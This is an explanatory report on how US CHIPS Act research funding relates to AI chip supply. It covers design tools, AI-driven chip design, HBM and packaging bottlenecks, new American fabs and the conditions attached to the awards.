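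Nguyen cites a laser at the Jefferson Lab in Virginia that reached 10 kilowatts as evidence that high power is possible. But that laser produced infrared light, with a wavelength more than a hundred times longer than EUV, and shorter wavelengths require a more energetic and better-focused electron beam. The Albany prototype will be a much better test. It is also an expensive, uncertain step for a company with so little earlier funding, and private investors often avoid such steps.

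### Design tools, digital twins and materials

Federal support for chip design has two goals. One is to develop better tools for designing the hardware that runs AI. The other is to use AI to design or manufacture hardware of any kind, including chips unrelated to AI accelerators.

The 2024 packaging call set aside $250 million for co-design and EDA, mostly for the first group. Conventional tools work largely on one die at a time, but dies in a package affect each other. A hot logic die, for example, warms the HBM beside it, and warm memory loses its charge faster and needs more frequent refreshing. Co-design software would calculate heat, power, mechanical stress and signals for the whole package before anyone builds it. Like the rest of the call, this area appears to have led to no awards, and therefore no tools.

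Natcast also planned a Design Enablement Gateway, an online service that would give members design software, reusable circuit blocks and the technical data needed to design chips for a particular factory. Start-ups and universities often struggle to afford these or to negotiate access. The service would have helped AI chip designers, among others, but it seems to have still been in preparation when Natcast closed.

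Another Natcast program used AI to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. In these circuits, the shape of each metal part affects how it behaves, and engineers normally adjust the shapes through many slow simulations. A trained model can estimate a shape's behavior almost instantly, so software can search for a shape that produces the desired behavior. Natcast chose Keysight, Princeton University and the University of Texas at Austin to share about $30 million. Natcast closed within a year of choosing them, probably before they could deliver finished tools. The chips would mainly have served communications and radar.

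The $285 million digital-twin institute, SMART USA, was a larger attempt to improve manufacturing. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, was to run it from North Carolina with about $1 billion in funding from all sources. A digital twin combines a simulation with measurements from real equipment. Engineers can use it to test a change in temperature or etching time before trying it on wafers, and machine learning can speed up the slowest calculations.

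The institute's five-year goals included cutting development cost and time by roughly 30 to 40 percent and training more than 100,000 workers and students. Nobody had yet tested these targets across the industry, and the institute never had the chance to meet them because Commerce terminated the award after paying only about 6 percent of it.

SandboxAQ's $500 million award is the largest federal investment in AI in this field, but it funds materials development, not chip design. *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Act Award for AI-Driven Semiconductor Material Development* (Jamison, 2026) lists four areas: process chemicals without PFAS (long-lasting fluorine compounds), catalysts, magnets without rare earths, and batteries. The company uses models trained on physics and chemistry data to screen millions of candidate materials, and plans to validate the best ones and bring them into production with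 industrial partners.

The process chemicals have the clearest link to AI accelerators, because chipmakers use PFAS in some resists and other production steps. Beyond passing screening, a new chemical has to be extremely pure, and a factory must check that it does not lower yields, which can take years. The award dates from June 2026, so it is too early to expect a material in use.

### What AI can do in chip design

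The strongest results in AI-driven design come from companies that work on the problem directly. Nvidia, for example, has a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits from which engineers build larger ones. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that moving the library to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI system now does it overnight on a single GPU.

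Google uses an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange parts of its accelerators. AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of the Trillium TPU, announced in 2024, with 6.2 percent less wiring than human experts' layouts. Shorter wires can save power and reduce delays. Other researchers have disputed how much better the method is than conventional software, but Google has used it for several years in multiple generations of TPUs.

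Newer AI agents can complete a small chip design from start to finish. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word description into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The agent wrote the code, tested it, fixed errors and adjusted the design until it could run at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation. The layout used a research-only model of a 7-nanometer process, so no factory could make the chip as it stood. A leading accelerator is far more complex, but the AI models these agents can use have improved considerably since March.

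Even when AI speeds up design, a foundry still needs months to make the first wafers from a finished layout, and a mistake can mean making them again. AI therefore saves the most time when it also finds errors before production.

CHIPS research money does not appear to have paid for any of these three results, though older public funding helped. Verkor's processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed with some support from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Arizona State University helped create the process model the agent used. Companies can now pay for much of this work themselves, but they have less reason to build free tools and shared test cases for outsiders, which is where Natcast's gateway could have been most useful.

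## Does domestic research change the supply of AI chips?

CHIPS research has not yet added to the supply of AI accelerators, and it probably won't add much before 2028. The new American capacity comes from factories that companies build mostly with their own money, with help from the incentives program and a tax credit.

Research could still affect supply later. It could increase the number of accelerators made worldwide, move more of their production to the United States, or replace a scarce part with one that is easier to make. Each can happen without the others. If TSMC builds a plant in Arizona instead of Taiwan, the United States gains production but the world gets no extra chips. A better packaging process could raise world output even if every accelerator is still made in Taiwan.

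### Which parts are scarce

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one limits output:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic dies / dies per accelerator), (HBM stacks / stacks per accelerator) and (packaging capacity / capacity per accelerator)

Suppose the world has enough logic dies for 3 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.2 million and enough HBM for 1 million. HBM then limits output to 1 million, so 10 percent more packaging would add no accelerators. Ten percent more HBM would add 100,000, but 30 percent more would add only 200,000, because packaging would run out at 1.2 million.

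The research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers, together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies.

Epoch AI estimated demand by inferring each company's chip sales from its revenue and multiplying them by the parts in each chip. It allowed for defects and, at Nvidia and AMD, for inventory. For supply, it divided TSMC's revenue by wafer prices, used Micron's estimates of the HBM market, and took CoWoS capacity from analysts. It also adjusted for timing, since a foundry makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before it ships. The resulting totals for 2025 were 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, $31.6 billion of HBM and 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers.

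These shares show how much AI companies could gain by outbidding other buyers. The four designers use 12 percent of advanced logic, so they could double their use by taking wafers from makers of phones and PCs. They already use 90 percent of CoWoS, so buying the rest would increase their use by only about 11 percent, and any further growth would require more capacity.

A high share does not prove a shortage, though. Few buyers outside AI want HBM or CoWoS, so the four designers would have a large share even in a glut. The estimates are also indirect, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and the designers do not report sales chip by chip. Epoch AI produced its ranges by running thousands of simulations with varied assumptions, but if the whole range for an assumption is wrong, the results are wrong too. Its newer quarterly data ends in 2025 and covers the same four designers,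 which leaves out Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, among others. Epoch AI considers its annual figures more reliable than its quarterly ones.

### How the shortage moved

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip supply from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded CoWoS, and the four designers' share of it fell to between 80 and 85 percent. HBM became the tighter limit during 2025, and by the second half of the year the four designers were using nearly all of it.

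One reason is that newer accelerators have much more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Their growing share of HBM somewhat overstates the change, because US export controls shut out Chinese buyers in December 2024.

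In late 2026, memory still appears to be the worst shortage. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports a forecast that the average HBM price will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. The 288 gigabytes in a B300 would then cost about $8,500, up from about $3,800. HBM also needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and PCs.

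The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the memory shortage to last through mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Memory sellers benefit when buyers expect a shortage, but Intel's chief executive, whose customers need memory for their computers, has also warned that 2027 could be worse than 2026 (Fan (2026), in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*).

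Logic has become scarce too. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which also makes chips for phones. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it made an exception for this one, TrendForce (2026) reported in April. In October, TSMC's chairman said the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would narrow (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

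The supply of CoWoS packaging was also still tight in July, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026).

### What a pilot line could add

TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025. If a research pilot line had handled 500 wafers a month and sold everything it made, its 6,000 wafers a year would have added 1 percent to the roughly 600,000 that TSMC could process in 2025. TSMC added 500 wafers of monthly capacity about every six days that year.

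The gap is still widening. In *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), Borecraft expects one converted display factory in Taiwan to pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, which is 80 times the output of the hypothetical pilot line.

But a pilot line is meant to improve processes that other factories can use. If a new technique raised the share of packages that survive assembly from 91 to 93 percent across all 600,000 wafers, output would rise by about 2.2 percent, more than twice what the pilot line could add by selling its own wafers. Output would rise by this much even if HBM were the scarcest part, because fewer memory stacks would be lost in failed packages.

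Research can have this effect only if a large manufacturer adopts it. TSMC has its own packaging engineers and a strong incentive to improve its yields, so an American laboratory would have to find something they had missed or help a competitor catch up. Substitutes could have a larger effect because they avoid the scarce factories. Kepler's memory is an attempt at such a substitute, but co-packaged optics would not change the need for HBM.

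Money also limits what research can do directly, because the entire $11 billion research budget would not pay for one new memory factory. A factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to open, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

### From laboratory to factory

A laboratory can show that a new material or process works on a few samples. A pilot line then tests it on full-size wafers, together with all the steps before and after it. A new insulating film, for example, may perform well alone but crack when the manufacturer attaches the dies. Engineers also heat and cool finished packages repeatedly to find joints that fail with age.

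If the process passes, a factory has to order equipment, install it and reproduce the results. Each customer then tests its own chip design on the new line before placing large orders. Production starts slowly, and yields improve as engineers find the causes of defects.

EUV lithography took about two decades to go from the laboratory to commercial production. High NA is moving faster because it improves on an existing technology. Intel received its first machine at the end of 2023 and expects high-volume manufacturing in 2028. 郑 reports that TSMC plans to start using High NA in 2030.

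Even copying a working process takes years. TSMC announced its second Arizona factory in December 2022 and finished the building in 2025, but expects volume production only in the third quarter of 2027. The factory will use a 3-nanometer process that TSMC already runs in Taiwan. Advanced chips take more than 1,000 manufacturing steps, and once the tools are in place, preparing the lines and increasing output can take up to a year, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*.

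The projects that Commerce selected in July 2026 are therefore unlikely to relieve the current shortage, and some could reach the market after it ends. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* of possible future overcapacity in memory. A start-up with an unproven product would struggle to win customers if established suppliers were cutting prices.

### The new American plants

The incentives program supports the main plants that will add AI-related capacity. The table shows each company's total award, including loans, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Some awards also cover other sites.

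| Company and site | Product | Current schedule | Award ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | Logic dies, later packaging | First factory running since late 2024; second due in third quarter of 2027 | 11,565 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging and testing | 2028 | 407 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Second half of 2028, as announced in 2024 | 958 |
| Micron, Idaho and New York | Memory | Idaho around mid-2027; New York in third quarter of 2030 | 6,440 |
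| Intel, Arizona and Ohio | Logic dies | Arizona running; Ohio due in 2030 | 7,865 |

Several of these dates have slipped. Amkor's plant was due in 2027, Micron's New York factory in 2028 and Intel's Ohio factory in 2026. Sean (2026) reports in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin* that Micron's first new Idaho factory will start processing wafers sooner. Finished memory will take months longer, and stacking it into HBM is a separate step.

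Private money pays for most of this construction. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on December 4, 2026, as part of a $265 billion plan (GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026)). Its CHIPS award, including loans, equals about 4 percent of that. The federal tax credit can be worth far more because it covers 35 percent of eligible costs, or $7 billion for a company with $20 billion of such costs. The credit applies only to projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground when it did.

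The subsidies probably mattered more when the plans were smaller. A hiring study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that chip companies were recruiting in expectation of government money as early as June 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act passed. But customer demand also affects when factories are built. TSMC brought its second Arizona factory forward because of demand for AI chips, while Intel delayed its Ohio project partly because it had too few orders.

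Arizona can already make some AI logic dies, but it cannot yet turn them into finished accelerators. In July 2026, Nvidia's first GB300 dies made in Arizona still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). No American plant appears to have taken over that work since. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only this year. Arizona also cannot make logic dies for Rubin until the second factory opens, because they need the 3-nanometer process.

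In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor signed a 10-year agreement to expand packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor. DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* describes plans in which TSMC would attach the chips to the wafer and Amkor would mount the result on a substrate. Both companies aim to start production in 2028.

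That would remove the trip to Taiwan for some accelerators, although most of their HBM and many of their substrates would still come from Asia. TSMC also plans to keep most of its most advanced chipmaking capacity abroad. Once it has built its announced factories, about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*.

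### Do the awards keep production in the country?

Foreign companies may apply to the incentives program, but they have to spend the money on facilities in the United States. Commerce normally pays after a company reaches a milestone, such as installing equipment, and can demand its money back if the company misses a project's final deadline. As of April 2026, GAO found that nine milestones were behind their expected dates, though none had passed its contractual deadline.

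Intel no longer faces most of these conditions. When Commerce took its stake in August 2025, it removed the milestones that Intel had yet to reach and treated all six projects as complete, because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs. One new condition discourages Intel from selling its factories but does not require it to make any particular number of chips. If Intel's share of its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share.

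Research is harder to keep in one country, because a company can develop a process in California and use it in Singapore, as Kepler plans to do before it starts production in the United States. Commerce may demand returns on its research awards, such as equity or royalties, which would give the government part of the profits wherever the company manufactures. A license to the company's patents could help Commerce bring in an American manufacturer, but making a chip process work also takes a lot of know-how that patents don't describe.

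American patent law adds some protection. If a university or small business owns a federally funded invention and gives another company the exclusive right to sell it in the United States, that company must normally make it substantially in the country. Agencies can waive the rule, and it does not cover products sold only abroad.

A country may have little control over the results of its research. American public research helped create EUV lithography, for example, but TSMC uses most of its EUV machines in Taiwan. TSMC's executives said in October that production at its overseas plants still costs more and will reduce its profit margins for years. A company that can choose where to use a new process will therefore often choose Asia, unless subsidies, tariffs or customers make up the difference.

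### What should the research money buy?

GAO argues that the delays in rebuilding the research center could prolong US dependence on foreign suppliers or let competitors take the lead. This is plausible for technologies that will reach factories in the 2030s. But GAO does not estimate how much the delay will reduce chip production, and the United States currently depends on foreign suppliers mainly because it lacks factories. Nvidia's Arizona dies would still have gone to Taiwan this year even if Natcast had survived.

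The industry argues for shared facilities because there is a gap between laboratories and factories. In *Semiconductor R&D Programs*, written while Natcast was still operating, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that competitors need places to work together on early research. Small companies cannot easily get time on a full packaging line, just as they cannot easily get time on High NA machines. A public line could give them that access and eventually give manufacturers a second source for a scarce material.

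The association represents companies that would have used the facilities, so it has an interest in the outcome. It also acknowledged that the programs still needed to set a research agenda that fits the needs of high-volume manufacturing. Otherwise, a shared center could produce good research that no manufacturer wants to use.

Cytera would have the United States fund critical bottlenecks and rely on allies for the rest, since he does not think it will ever be fully self-sufficient in chips. He points to US-JOINT, in which 12 American and Japanese companies develop packaging together, with their own cleanrooms and test lines. In his view, modest public funding can reduce the risk of being first and attract private investors, at far less cost than copying Taiwan's foundries.

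It is hard to choose which bottleneck research should target. The main shortage moved from packaging to memory in about a year, while the packaging awards Commerce planned in 2024 were to last five years. Research money is better suited to problems that will outlast the current shortage, such as the energy needed to move data. By that standard, optical links and denser memory are reasonable choices, even if they arrive too late to help in 2027.

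Critics of the government's equity stake in Intel, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warn of "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism". A government that owns shares in one company may favor it over a rival with better technology. This risk is greater in research, where nobody yet knows which approach will work.

Supporters can reply that taxpayers should benefit when a subsidized company succeeds. The government's Intel stake was worth $8.9 billion when it was agreed and about $44.6 billion by mid-July 2026. But that gain is weak evidence about chip supply, and Intel no longer has to report progress on the milestones that Commerce removed.
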